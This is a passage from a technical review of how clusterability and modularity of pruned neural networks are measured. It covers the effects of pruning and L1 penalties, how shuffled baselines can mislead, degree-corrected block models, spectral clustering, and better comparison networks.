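The prediction held on MNIST, where the excess after pruning was more than six times as large for different digits as for the same digit. On Fashion-MNIST the difference nearly vanished after pruning, and the 0.409 for different classes was almost the same as the 0.408 for networks that memorized noise. The absolute n-cut of the pruned Fashion-MNIST networks was higher for different classes (8.637) than for the same class (8.447), which is the opposite of the prediction.

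The two versions also differ in difficulty. Before pruning, the MNIST networks reached 99 percent test accuracy on the same-digit task and 93 percent on the other, so the harder task might produce a larger excess for some other reason. It would be more direct to test whether one cluster responds to the left image and another to the right.

Filan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the small convolutional network, with the two images in separate input channels. The networks again did better relative to their shuffles when the classes differed, but after pruning, none of the 20 networks beat all its shuffles. On MNIST, where a lower score means a more modular network, the networks scored 0.378 above their shuffles for the same digit and 0.206 above them for different digits. The task affected the score, but in most conditions the effect was too small to offset whatever gave the shuffles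 their advantage.

The largest excess among the unregularized MLPs with ordinary starting weights came from a task with many shared parts. The network took two numbers, x and y, and computed 512 polynomials, each a sum of some of the nine terms from 1 to x²y². It could compute each term once and use it in 256 outputs. The excess was 0.379 before pruning and 1.292 afterward. This fits the idea that reusable sub-tasks promote clusters, but the network had 2 inputs and 512 outputs instead of 784 and 10, which changes the graph regardless of the task.

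Networks trained on a mixture of two datasets had n-cuts between those of networks trained on each dataset alone. Filan and colleagues had predicted that the mixture would give a lower n-cut than either dataset if different regions of a network specialize in different kinds of input. They combined MNIST with LINES, a set of images of white vertical lines labeled by the number of lines. Without dropout, the pruned networks averaged 8.880 on MNIST, 7.361 on LINES and 7.955 when both datasets supplied examples of every class. The average was 8.26 when LINES supplied classes 0 to 4 and MNIST supplied 5 to 9. One would expect this last version to favor separate regions, because it keeps the two kinds of input apart even in the outputs, but its n-cut was higher than that of the overlapping mixture.

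With dropout, too, networks trained on the mixtures scored between those trained on the two original datasets. This is evidence, though not decisive, against a simple link between kinds of input and clusters. Filan and colleagues caution that LINES is artificial and that the dropout networks trained on it reached only 30 percent test accuracy. They also report no shuffles for the mixtures, so the comparison is of absolute clusterability, which also depends on how training distributes the sizes of the weights.

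### Measurements at several pruning levels

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured how the scores change between no pruning and 90 percent sparsity in DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each of its 12 blocks has an MLP with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs. Zhang turned each MLP into a graph, divided it into 12 clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 20 layer shuffles.

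The pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of absolute value and typical input strength. After pruning, Zhang trained the model for two more epochs to recover its accuracy. An unpruned copy got the same extra training, a control that the earlier experiments lacked.

| Weights removed | Excess over the shuffles | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None, extra training only | 0.27 | 81.6% |
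| 10% | 0.27 | 81.5% |
| 30% | 0.27 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 81.6% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 76.9% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 61.5% |

The original model also had an excess of 0.27, so the extra training changed nothing by itself. Removing up to 30 percent of the weights didn't change the average either. Beyond that, the excess rose at an increasing rate and was largest in a model that had lost 20 points of accuracy. A higher score at extreme sparsity therefore doesn't show that a network is better organized. Zhang reports only how far the n-cuts were below those of the shuffles, not the n-cuts themselves, so we don't know how much of the fall in n-cut the shuffles account for in this model.

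Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs, yet it gave an excess of 0.48 at 70 percent sparsity. Wanda's tendency to remove weights from usually weak inputs therefore can't explain most of the increase, though it might create an uneven pattern that the shuffles lack. Zhang attributes most of the increase at that sparsity to the positions of the removed weights, because the excess was only 0.33 against a nonzero shuffle.

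The average also hides large differences between blocks. At 90 percent sparsity, the excess ranged from 0.22 in one block to 1.77 in another.

Pruning also raised the share of clusters with fewer than 1 percent of a block's units from 20 percent to about 40 percent, or roughly five of the twelve clusters in each block. These small clusters may account for part of the increase in the excess up to 70 percent sparsity. Between 70 and 90 percent, their number stayed the same while the excess nearly doubled, so they could have contributed further only if their links to the rest of the network weakened.

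*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) compared pruned networks with a pruned random matrix. The networks were recurrent, had 128 hidden units and were trained to recognize spoken digits. Their units exchanged brief pulses, each of which arrived after a delay. In the ordinary networks, training set the delay of every connection separately. In the spatial networks, training could change each unit's position in a plane, and the delay of a connection was the distance between its two units.

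Mészáros and colleagues removed the 5 to 30 percent of connections with the longest delays and computed Q from the remaining connections, ignoring their weights. In the ordinary networks, Q rose much as it did in the random matrix. This is the clearest case of a trained network in which the missing edges are enough to explain the rise in Q after pruning.

Q rose clearly more in the spatial networks, but geometry could explain this. Removing the longest connections between points in a plane leaves mostly connections between neighbors, and such graphs have a high Q however the points were placed. A fairer baseline would be a network with randomly positioned units and its longest connections also removed.

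Without such a baseline, it's easy to mistake the effect of missing edges for organization. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) studied networks for classifying chest X-rays, each built from random graphs of 32 nodes. The method ranks a graph's edges by one of three importance measures and removes the least important ones before training. The average Q rose for every measure and every kind of random graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, it rose from 0.267 to between 0.325 and 0.397. The paper describes the result as a more structured organization.

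Training never changes these graphs, so their Q can't reflect anything the weights learned. Training affects only how many edges the method removes, since the search keeps the smallest network that performs as well as the original. In two of the three kinds of graph, the more parameters a measure removed, the higher the average Q. The paper's modularity comparison has no control that removes the same number of edges at random, which would show whether the choice of edges also raised Q.

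## L1 penalties and uneven degrees

Without dropout, the layer shuffles of the VGG networks were far more clusterable than the networks themselves. An L1 penalty produced the same reversal in MLPs, which were more clusterable than their shuffles when trained on the same images without a penalty. Filan and colleagues trained five MLPs on MNIST with an L1 penalty and pruned them in the usual way. The networks' n-cut averaged 10.063, while their shuffles averaged 2.72, about 22 standard deviations lower. Taken at face value, these scores mean that moving the weights to random positions made the networks far more modular.

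### Scores with L1 and L2 penalties

Each row gives averages over five networks. The polynomial task is the one with two inputs and 512 outputs.

| Network and task | Penalty | Network's n-cut, before and after pruning | Shuffles' n-cut, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | L1 | 9.06, 10.063 | 6.50, 2.72 |
| MLP, MNIST | L2 | 9.639, 8.335 | 9.387, 8.599 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 8.41, 9.94 | 7.21, 4.59 |
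| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | L2 | 9.468, 8.524 | 9.185, 8.746 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | L1 | 10.31, 9.31 | 5.30, 3.05 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | L2 | 8.050, 10.754 | 10.252, 9.764 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 9.98, 10.28 | 7.49, 8.62 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | L2 | 9.303, 10.445 | 10.578, 9.976 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L1 | 5.294, 4.701 | 2.074, 0.741 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 8.548, 8.701 | 2.104, 1.730 |
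| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 and dropout | 8.355, 6.135 | 8.246, 7.994 |
| MLP, polynomials | L1 | 9.210, 6.665 | 9.278, 8.468 |
| MLP, polynomials | L2 | 8.115, 8.438 | 9.867, 9.800 |

None of the 25 L1 networks trained on images had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, either before or after pruning. On MNIST, L1 lowered the average n-cut of unpruned MLPs from 10.024 to 9.06, but it lowered that of their shuffles much further, from 10.165 to 6.50. Pruning then raised the L1 networks' n-cut by 1 and lowered that of their shuffles by almost 4. These networks still classified about 98 percent of the test images correctly, so failed training doesn't explain why they had higher n-cuts than their shuffles.

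The L2 penalty affected the shuffled MLPs much less, but in VGG it lowered the shuffled networks' values to about 2 even before pruning.

The polynomial task is the exception for L1. After pruning, all five L1 networks scored below all their shuffles. The average gap was 1.803, larger than the 1.292 for networks trained on the same task without a penalty.

### How a shuffle can break a network apart

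The likely explanation is that L1 training concentrates large weights on a few units and the shuffle scatters those weights. This is an inference, because Filan and colleagues don't report the degrees of their units or the cluster sizes in the shuffled networks.

An L1 penalty tends to remove whole units, because once a unit's outgoing weights are small, its incoming weights barely affect the error and the penalty shrinks them too. Most of the remaining weight is then in a small set of units with many strong connections to one another.

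Suppose 1 percent of the weights in a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs are large, or 655 weights, and the rest are negligible. In the trained network, the large weights could all run between 32 inputs and 32 outputs, which gives each of these units about 20 edges. This core has 64 percent of its possible edges, so it is connected and hard to divide.

A layer shuffle spreads the same 655 weights over all 256 units on each side, or about 2.6 per unit. About 8 percent of the units on each side get none, and about four of the weights join two units that have no other connections. The rest of the layer is much easier to divide into modules than the core was. The one-pass rule for random layers gives a Q of about 0.05 for the core and 0.25 for the shuffled layer.

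In a whole MLP, a hidden unit also has edges to the layer on its other side, so fragments are rarer. Their number depends very strongly on how many weights are large. If 1 percent of the weights in every matrix of the standard MLP are large, a shuffle creates about 0.4 detached pairs on average. At 0.5 percent, it creates about 11, enough to fill nearly all of the twelve clusters while cutting very little edge weight.

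Sparsity can also lower the n-cut of shuffled networks without breaking them into fragments. With 0.5 percent of the weights nonzero, the mean degree is 2.2, and Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a Q of about 0.65. For twelve clusters of equal volume, that corresponds to an n-cut of about 3. The observed n-cut of 2.72 could therefore come from fragments, from divisions of a very sparse graph that happen to cut few edges, or from both.

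Either way, roughly 95 percent of the weights that survived pruning would have to be very small. A pair of connected units, one in the third hidden layer and one in the fourth, has about 76 surviving weights besides the one that joins them. If each is a thousandth of the joining weight, a cluster made of just that pair adds 0.04 to the n-cut. If each is a hundredth, the cluster adds 0.28, which is no longer negligible.

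The dropout results fit this explanation. Dropout keeps a network from relying on a few units, so it should spread the weight more evenly. In unpruned VGG networks, adding dropout raised the shuffles' n-cut from 3.819 to 8.283 without a penalty and from 2.104 to 8.246 with L2. However, any concentration in the VGG networks without dropout or a penalty must have a cause other than L1.

The polynomial task also fits this explanation. Its 512 outputs all need incoming weights, which make up 40 percent of the network's weights, so training can't concentrate them on a few outputs. The shuffles of the pruned L1 networks scored 8.468 instead of 2.72. MNIST allows more concentration because many edge pixels carry no information.

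In the small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with L1, pruning raised the shuffles' n-cut from 7.49 to 8.62. This row of the table is harder to explain, because we would expect the n-cut to fall if pruning had only removed small weights and left the large ones in place. The networks kept training during pruning, which may have spread their weights again.

Filan and colleagues conclude that the two penalties sometimes produce "remarkably unclusterable networks". For L1, the shuffled networks used for comparison may explain this result, because the pruned L1 networks' own n-cut of 10.063 is close to that of unpruned MLPs without a penalty. Shuffling a layer preserves a network's sparsity but evens out its degrees, so sparsity can inflate the modularity of the shuffled networks more than that of the trained one. Comparing the trained network with rewired versions that preserve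 each unit's degree would avoid this.

Uneven degrees also weaken the theoretical lower bound on Q. Agdur and colleagues extend their bound to graphs with a few very large degrees, provided the share of vertices with degree at least x is at most A(d/x)ˢ⁻¹, where d is the mean degree, A is a constant and s is above 2. In large enough graphs, Q is still at least a constant divided by √d, but that constant can be tiny. It is 0.006 for s = 2.5 and A = 1, compared with about 0.26 for a graph with nearly equal degrees.

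### What Q subtracts for uneven degrees

High-degree units have many edges to one another even if the edges are placed at random. Q allows for this by subtracting the edge weight expected from the degrees. The expectation comes from the configuration model, a random graph with the same degrees as the original. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes how to generate one by giving every vertex as many stubs as it has edges and then joining the stubs in random pairs until none are left.

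Unit i has dᵢ stubs, and each has a chance of about dⱼ/2m of meeting one of unit j's, where m is the number of edges. The expected number of edges between the two units is therefore:

Pᵢⱼ = dᵢdⱼ/2m

*Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* derives the same formula without using stubs. It requires that each vertex's expected degree equal its actual degree, and that the expected number of edges between two vertices be a function of one vertex's degree times the same function of the other's. Only this formula meets both requirements.

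The formula is slightly inexact because a stub can't pair with itself, so it has only 2m − 1 possible partners. McDiarmid and Skerman show that using the exact version changes the highest possible Q by less than 1/(2m − 1). For the pruned MLP, with about 40,000 edges, this bound is about 0.00001.

A larger problem is that random pairing can join a vertex to itself or join the same two vertices twice. Fosdick and colleagues consider four vertices of degrees 2, 2, 1 and 1, whose stubs can pair up in 15 ways. Only 8 of these produce a graph with neither defect. The defects are rare enough to ignore in large, sparse graphs without very high degrees, but this isn't guaranteed for a particular finite graph.

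### When two hubs should share more than one edge

The formula fails when the product of two hubs' degrees exceeds 2m, because it then gives an expected edge count above one, and a single weight connects the two units. In the pruned MLP, 2m is about 80,000. If a unit in the first hidden layer has kept 500 edges and one in the second has kept 300, the expected number of edges between them is 150,000/80,000, or about 1.9. Even if the weight between them survived, putting both units in the same cluster would lower Q, because 1 − 1.9 is negative.

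Evenly pruned networks don't have this problem. Typical units in these two layers would have about 104 and 51 edges, and the expected number of edges between one such unit from each layer would be 0.07. The formula is therefore unreliable in the same networks where the layer shuffle is a poor baseline. In a weighted graph, an expected weight above 1 is possible, but the expected weight can still exceed the largest weight in the network.

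*Gene communities in co-expression networks across different tissues* (2023) avoids the configuration model partly for this reason, noting that the largest degrees in real networks often far exceed what the formula can handle. It uses a random graph model that preserves each vertex's degree on average and allows at most one edge between any two vertices.

Fosdick and colleagues tested how much the choice of random graph matters, using a network of social support in two South Indian villages. They compared the usual Q with a version whose random graphs contain no self-loops and count repeated edges differently. When there were more than two communities, a local search starting from the same 100 random partitions usually ended in different partitions under the two scores. A second algorithm, which merges communities step by step, found the same best partition under both scores, although its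 partitions matched at only 43 percent of the steps. The choice of random graph can change which units are grouped together, but it doesn't always change the best partition.

### Layers that cannot connect

The configuration model also pairs stubs without regard to layers, although an MLP has weights only between adjacent layers. For the standard MLP with all weights equal, 64 percent of the expected edges join units that can't be connected.

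Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, solves this for graphs with two sides and edges only between them, such as a single weight matrix. The expected number of edges is zero for two units on the same side. For unit i on one side and unit j on the other, it is:

Pᵢⱼ = dᵢdⱼ/m

Barber's formula divides by m instead of 2m because each stub can pair only with the m stubs on the opposite side. In the core of 32 by 32 units, two units on opposite sides share an edge with probability 0.64. Barber's formula gives this value, as it should for a core with no groups, while the usual formula gives 0.32.

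Barber points out that the usual Q always imposes a penalty for placing two units from the same side in one module. The size of the effect follows from the definitions. If a cluster holds a share a of the edge weight on one side and a share b of that on the other, the two scores are related by:

bipartite Q = usual Q + ¼ Σ (a − b)², summed over the clusters

The usual Q and the bipartite Q agree when every cluster holds equal shares of both sides. Otherwise, the usual Q is lower. In a dense layer with equal weights, the bipartite Q is zero for every partition.

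Barber's formula extends to an MLP, although this step is not in the paper. Within each weight matrix, the expected weight between two units is the total weight that one sends times the total weight that the other receives, divided by the total weight of the matrix. Under this version of Q, a cluster made of whole layers contains exactly the expected amount of edge weight. The depth split that had a usual Q of 0.32 therefore scores zero, whether the network is trained or has equal weights. Two equally large, fully separate streams from input to output would still score 0.5.

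Recurrent networks have no fixed sending and receiving sides, since every unit can do both. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review, describes how to make a directed graph bipartite by entering each vertex twice, once as a source and once as a target. A unit can then belong to one cluster for the signals it sends and another for those it receives.

### Block models that sort units by degree

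Some methods look for groups by fitting a statistical model instead of maximizing Q. In a stochastic block model, every vertex belongs to a group, and the probability of an edge depends only on the groups of the two vertices it connects. The best grouping is the one that makes the observed graph most likely. This model can describe many patterns besides modules, including a dense core with a sparse periphery.

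*Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2010) shows that the standard stochastic blockmodel often sorts vertices by degree when degrees are uneven. High-degree vertices have many edges to one another, and the model can reproduce this by putting them in their own group. Because it assigns each vertex to only one group, it misses the real communities whenever sorting by degree fits better.

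Their correction gives every vertex its own parameter for its expected degree. The probability of an edge then depends on the two groups and on both of these parameters. Both versions choose the groups with the highest value of:

score = Σ pᵣₛ ln(pᵣₛ/eᵣₛ), summed over all ordered pairs of groups r and s

Here pᵣₛ is the probability that a random edge, followed in a random direction, leads from group r to group s. The versions differ only in eᵣₛ, the value pᵣₛ would have without group structure. In the uncorrected model, eᵣₛ is the product of the two groups' shares of the vertices, and in the corrected model it is the product of their shares of the volume.

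One of Karrer and Newman's tests shows what this changes. They generated networks of 1,000 vertices in two equally large communities, with expected degrees of 10 or 30 assigned independently of community. When half of the edges follow the communities and the other half are random, the expected scores are:

| Division into two groups | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| By community | 0.131 | 0.131 |
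| By degree | 0.262 | 0 |

The uncorrected model favors the division by degree, but the corrected model does not favor it at all. The experiments match this calculation. At this mixture, the uncorrected model did not recover the communities at all, even when Karrer and Newman started the search from the true ones. The corrected model's groups had a normalized mutual information above 0.7 with the true communities, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 is a perfect match.

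The same failure occurs in real networks. In a karate club of 34 members that had split after a dispute, the uncorrected model separated members with many friendships from members with few. The corrected model recovered the two factions with one mistake. In a network of 1,222 political blogs, the match with the liberal and conservative labels was 0.0001 without the correction and 0.72 with it. The uncorrected model scored its own division higher than the true one, so the search algorithm did not cause the failure.

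*Mixture Models and Networks* (2020), an overview of these methods, likewise notes that models that don't correct for degree often find only a core and a periphery when degrees are very uneven. A trained network with a few strong units and many weak ones is likely to give that result. The core may still contain real modules, and the strong units may have only their strength in common.

The corrected model can still report groups that differ in degree, but only if their edges differ from what the degrees alone would predict. Karrer and Newman list other limits: the researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance, the number of parameters grows with the network, and the correction makes little difference when degrees are nearly equal.

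Degree correction doesn't remove the effect of layers either. Grouping the units of the equal-weight dense MLP by layer gives a corrected score of about 1.1, far above the 0.131 for the communities in the test. A block model fitted to a whole network may therefore return only its layers. As with Q, we can avoid this by fixing the layers in advance and looking for groups within them.

### Hubs and weak units in spectral clustering

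Uneven degrees also cause problems for spectral clustering. *Spectral redemption* (2013) explains that in sparse graphs, the highest-degree vertices determine the largest eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. A hub with x neighbors that have no other edges produces an eigenvalue of √x. The eigenvectors for these eigenvalues are large around such hubs and nearly zero elsewhere, so they contain little information about communities. If there are enough of these eigenvectors, the one that separates the communities is no longer among the first few.

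The paper illustrates this with a network of 4,000 vertices in two communities. The average vertex has 2.5 edges within its own community and 0.5 to the other. In theory, the communities produce an eigenvalue of 3.5, just above the upper limit of 3.46 for eigenvalues from random structure. But uneven degrees push some of the random eigenvalues higher, and the second eigenvector is unrelated to the communities.

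Laplacians have similar problems in sparse graphs. With the normalized Laplacian that Filan and colleagues use, the main risk is weakly connected units, such as those in dangling sets. Deleting the hubs is a poor solution because it discards much of the information and can break a sparse graph into pieces.

Degrees also affect the coordinates that the k-means step uses. *Regularized Spectral Clustering under the Degree-Corrected Stochastic Blockmodel* analyzes the eigenvectors of D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), a symmetric matrix related to that Laplacian. Without noise, each group lies along its own ray from the origin, with its units at distances proportional to the square roots of their degrees. K-means groups units that are close together, so it may split a group by separating its high-degree units from its low-degree ones.

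Row normalization prevents this by dividing each unit's coordinates by its distance from the origin. All units of a group then land on the same point. But a unit with a small degree starts close to the origin, where noise can easily change its direction, and the division magnifies that noise.

Filan and colleagues' algorithm removes the star without row normalization. Its eigenvectors equal those of the symmetric matrix after each eigenvector entry is divided by the square root of the corresponding unit's degree, which cancels the differences in distance from the origin. The division also magnifies the noise in weakly connected units, so they can still end up far from the rest of their group and distort the clusters.

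The political blogs show that normalization alone isn't enough. Spectral clustering with row normalization put 1,144 of the 1,222 blogs in one group. With regularization, which adds a constant to every degree, the same method misplaced about 80 blogs, and changing the constant made little difference. Leaving out the 10% of blogs closest to the origin reduced the errors to 44 in 1,100. In simulated networks with highly uneven degrees, normalization improved on regularization alone.

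*Spectral redemption* proposes replacing A with the non-backtracking matrix, which describes walks along edges that never immediately reverse. A walk that leaves a hub can't return to it at the next step, so hubs no longer dominate the eigenvalues. Dangling trees contribute only zero eigenvalues, since a walk that enters one can't leave. In simulations with two equal communities, the method detected them down to the threshold below which no algorithm can.

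The protection is incomplete. *Localized eigenvectors of the non-backtracking matrix* (2015) found no eigenvectors concentrated on a few vertices in several real networks, but shows that they can exist and may make the partition worse. The method is also most useful in very sparse graphs, and the pruned MLP's mean degree of 44 may be high enough for ordinary spectral methods. An L1 network with only a few large weights per unit is a better candidate. But the standard matrix records only whether an edge exists, so researchers would have to choose a threshold below which a weight doesn't count, and the graph's sparsity would depend on that choice.

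## Comparison networks that hold sparsity and degrees fixed

A layer shuffle preserves each layer's sparsity but evens out the degrees of its units. If a trained network scores below its layer shuffles, the cause could be its degrees, which units are connected, or where its large weights are. Comparison networks that preserve more of the trained network help distinguish these causes. They treat the mask (the pattern of zero and nonzero weights) separately from the sizes of the nonzero weights.

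| Comparison | How to build it | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer shuffle | Rearrange all entries of each weight matrix | Sparsity and weight sizes in each layer | Degrees, mask and placement of weights |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Swap the ends of connections within each matrix, then rearrange the nonzero weights | The above, plus each unit's number of edges | Which units connect, and placement of weights |
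| Nonzero shuffle | Rearrange only the nonzero weights of each matrix | The above, plus the whole mask | Placement of weights |
| Random pruning | Remove weights at random instead of the smallest, with the same training | Sparsity, task and training time | Which weights go, and often the accuracy |
| Matched training | Train with another penalty or method, then select networks with equal sparsity and accuracy | Sparsity, accuracy and task | Everything else the training method affects |
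| Random-label training | Run the same procedure on labels without a pattern | Architecture, sparsity and procedure | What there is to learn |

The two shuffles and the rewiring split a network's excess modularity over its layer shuffles into three parts. The drop in n-cut from the layer shuffles to the rewired copies comes from the degrees. The further drop to the nonzero shuffles comes from which units the mask connects, beyond what the degrees imply. Any remaining difference between the nonzero shuffles and the trained network comes from the placement of the weights.

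### Results with the nonzero shuffle

Filan and colleagues compared pruned MLPs with both shuffles and showed results for a few representative networks. The trained networks were more clusterable than their nonzero shuffles, so the mask alone doesn't explain their scores. The nonzero shuffles were more clusterable than the layer shuffles. The researchers took this as a sign that pruning removes the right weights to promote clusterability.

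The network-by-network results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* support the first conclusion better than the second. These results use four clusters, and each row here averages ten pruned networks.

| Training | Trained networks | Nonzero shuffles | Layer shuffles | Networks below all their nonzero shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 | 7 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.840 | 1.905 | 2.037 | 9 |
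| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.726 | 1.794 | 2.015 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.060 | 2.020 | 2.003 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 1.840 | 1.871 | 1.996 | 2 |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the placement of the weights lowered the n-cut by 0.06 to 0.07, with or without dropout. The mask's effect varied far more. With dropout, the mask lowered the n-cut by 0.13 on MNIST and 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST. Without dropout, it lowered the n-cut by 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST but raised it by 0.03 on MNIST. In nine of the ten MNIST networks trained without dropout, the mask was less clusterable than a random mask with the same sparsity.

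On MNIST, dropout lowered the n-cut of both the trained networks and the nonzero shuffles by 0.16, but hardly changed that of the layer shuffles. Dropout therefore seems to lower n-cut almost entirely by changing the mask. We don't know whether it changed the units' degrees or which units connect, because Filan and colleagues didn't use degree-preserving rewiring.

Pruning Zhang's vision transformer to 70 percent sparsity also increased its excess modularity mainly through the mask. Before pruning, the excess came entirely from placement.

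The last column of the table is a strict test for the Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout. All ten had a lower n-cut than the average of their nonzero shuffles, but for each network, between 3 and 25 percent of those shuffles had lower n-cuts still. The standard deviation among a single network's nonzero shuffles was as high as 0.15, compared with about 0.02 for the layer shuffles. A few units attached by only one or two connections could cause this variation. If a shuffle happens to put tiny weights on those connections, the units are nearly detached and the n-cut drops.

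These p-values also suggest that each network was compared with fewer distinct shuffles than the 320 reported. Each p-value corresponds to a number of lower-scoring shuffles that is a multiple of ten. This would be nearly impossible by chance, but we would expect it if the code counted each of 32 shuffles ten times. If so, a network that scored below all its shuffles would have a p-value of 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of 1/321. The averages would still be usable, though less precise.

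### Rewiring that keeps the degrees

Degree-preserving rewiring repeatedly picks two nonzero weights in the same matrix, one from unit a to unit c and one from unit b to unit d. If the weights from a to d and from b to c are both zero, it swaps the endpoints, so that the first weight now runs from a to d and the second from b to c. All four units keep the same number of edges in that matrix. After several swaps per edge, the mask is usually close to random apart from the degrees. Because each swap stays within one matrix, it never creates a connection that the architecture doesn't allow.

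This comparison fixes the main problem with the layer shuffle in networks trained with an L1 penalty. If all the edges of a layer run between 32 inputs and 32 outputs, every swap keeps them among those units, so the rewired copy has the same dense core. Isolated units stay isolated, and units without outgoing weights don't gain any.

However, rewiring doesn't preserve detached fragments. If two units share an edge and have no others, a single swap connects each of them to a different unit. The nonzero shuffle leaves such a pair detached. If a trained network scores well below its rewired copies but not below its nonzero shuffles, we should check the cluster sizes before concluding that the mask contains real groups.

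When weights differ in size, the swaps preserve the number of edges at each unit but not their total weight, which affects the n-cut. Preserving the totals as well would be better, but this conflicts with keeping the same set of weights. If the weights all differ, a unit's total generally determines which weights it has, so fixing the totals of both the sending and the receiving units would leave every weight where it started.

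One compromise is to change the weights slightly. For the four weights that connect units a and b to units c and d, researchers can add a small amount to the absolute weights from a to c and from b to d, and subtract the same amount from the other two. Each unit's total absolute weight stays the same, as long as no absolute weight falls below zero. This also works in a layer without zeros, where the ordinary swap has no empty connection to move a weight to. But it changes the distribution of weight sizes, which affects the modularity score by itself. Researchers could report both versions and check whether they agree.

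Kashtan and Alon (2005), who evolved simulated circuits and neural networks, used random networks with the same degrees to put Q on a common scale:

normalized Q = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Here Q_rand is the average Q of the random networks, and Q_max is the highest Q that a network with those degrees can reach. Suppose a sparse and a dense network both have a Q of 0.35 and a Q_max of 0.85. If Q_rand is 0.25 for the sparse network and 0.05 for the dense one, their normalized values are 0.17 and 0.38. The sparse network's value is lower because more of its Q comes from its sparsity and degrees.

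### Random pruning and matched training

Random pruning shows what would have happened if pruning had removed other weights, which the shuffles can't show because they all start from a finished network. It starts from the same trained network as magnitude pruning and follows the same schedule, but removes weights regardless of their size. If magnitude pruning lowers the n-cut more than random pruning does, it matters which weights are removed.

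The two pruned networks will differ in other ways. Random pruning usually lowers accuracy more, and it leaves a wider mix of weight sizes, which by itself raises Q somewhat more. A fair comparison therefore measures how far each pruned network's Q is from that of its own shuffles, and removes the same share of weights from each layer in both networks.

Matched training compares networks whose training differed in some way other than sparsity. Filan and colleagues' dropout experiment on MNIST comes close to this. Both groups of networks were 90 percent sparse, their test accuracies were 98.4 and 97.9 percent, and their layer shuffles had nearly the same n-cut. Sparsity therefore can't explain why the dropout networks had a lower n-cut.

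Networks with the same sparsity can still differ in measured modularity after their weights are shuffled. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the Laplacian to the training error, which directly rewards networks that are easy to divide. They used their smaller MLP and pruned it to 90 percent sparsity as usual.

| Networks | Network's n-cut | Shuffles' n-cut | Below all shuffles | Test accuracy |
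|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, ordinary training | 10.020 | 10.035 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Unpruned, eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Pruned, ordinary training | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Pruned, eigenvalue penalty | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The eigenvalue penalty, which is designed to make networks clusterable, lowered the n-cut of the pruned networks by 1.60, but it also lowered their shuffles' n-cut by 1.12, or 70 percent as much. The penalty must have changed the sizes of the weights, since the pruned networks had the same share of zeros with and without it. Before pruning, the shuffles' n-cut fell even more than the trained networks' did, so most of the networks trained with the penalty looked less clusterable than chance. Matching networks on their shuffles' n-cut as well as on sparsity is better, because weights that are tiny but not zero also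 affect that n-cut.

### When a comparison hides the effect

A comparison network can also hold too much fixed. If a task has separate parts, training may shrink the weights between the corresponding groups of units, and magnitude pruning then removes them. The resulting mask is evidence of modularity, but the nonzero shuffle keeps the mask fixed, so the comparison doesn't count that evidence.

A calculation that is not from any of these papers shows how large this effect can be. It uses two layers of 256 units, each divided into two equal groups. Before pruning, weights within groups are 3 and weights between groups are 1, which gives a Q of 0.25. Magnitude pruning to 90 percent sparsity leaves only weights within groups, while random pruning leaves a mixture of weights within and between groups. The last row of the table is the L1 example, in which 655 equal weights connect 32 units to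 32 others without any groups.

| Layer | Its own Q | Layer shuffle | Degree-preserving rewiring | Nonzero shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, magnitude pruning | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| Groups, random pruning | 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Core of 32 by 32 units, no groups | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The values for the random arrangements come from the one-pass rule used earlier, so the best partitions would score somewhat higher. After magnitude pruning, the layer consists of two separate halves, but the nonzero shuffle has the same Q, so the comparison shows no excess. After random pruning, comparison with the nonzero shuffle does reveal the groups, because only their larger weights now distinguish them. In the core, the layer shuffle makes the trained layer look far less modular than chance, while the other two comparisons correctly show no difference.

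Only degree-preserving rewiring gets all three cases right, and it could fail too. If training gives the units in one group many more edges than units in other groups, part of the structure is in the degrees, and rewiring preserves that part.

A low score against the nonzero shuffle therefore shouldn't count as evidence against modularity unless the mask is known to be unrelated to the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random labels, and when the networks couldn't learn those labels, they scored the same as their layer shuffles, so pruning alone didn't produce a clusterable mask. In networks that do learn, a clusterable mask probably reflects something about the learned weights, though not necessarily separate functions.

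### Is a pruned network clusterable by definition?

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, covered *Clusterability in Neural Networks* in 2021. Zach, the contributor who wrote the summary, found the experiments well designed but the results mixed. Zach added that pruning seems definable in terms of clusterability, and was therefore less enthusiastic about the results for pruned networks. The newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah, raised a different question in his own comment, discussed below, though Zach's objection is sometimes attributed to him.

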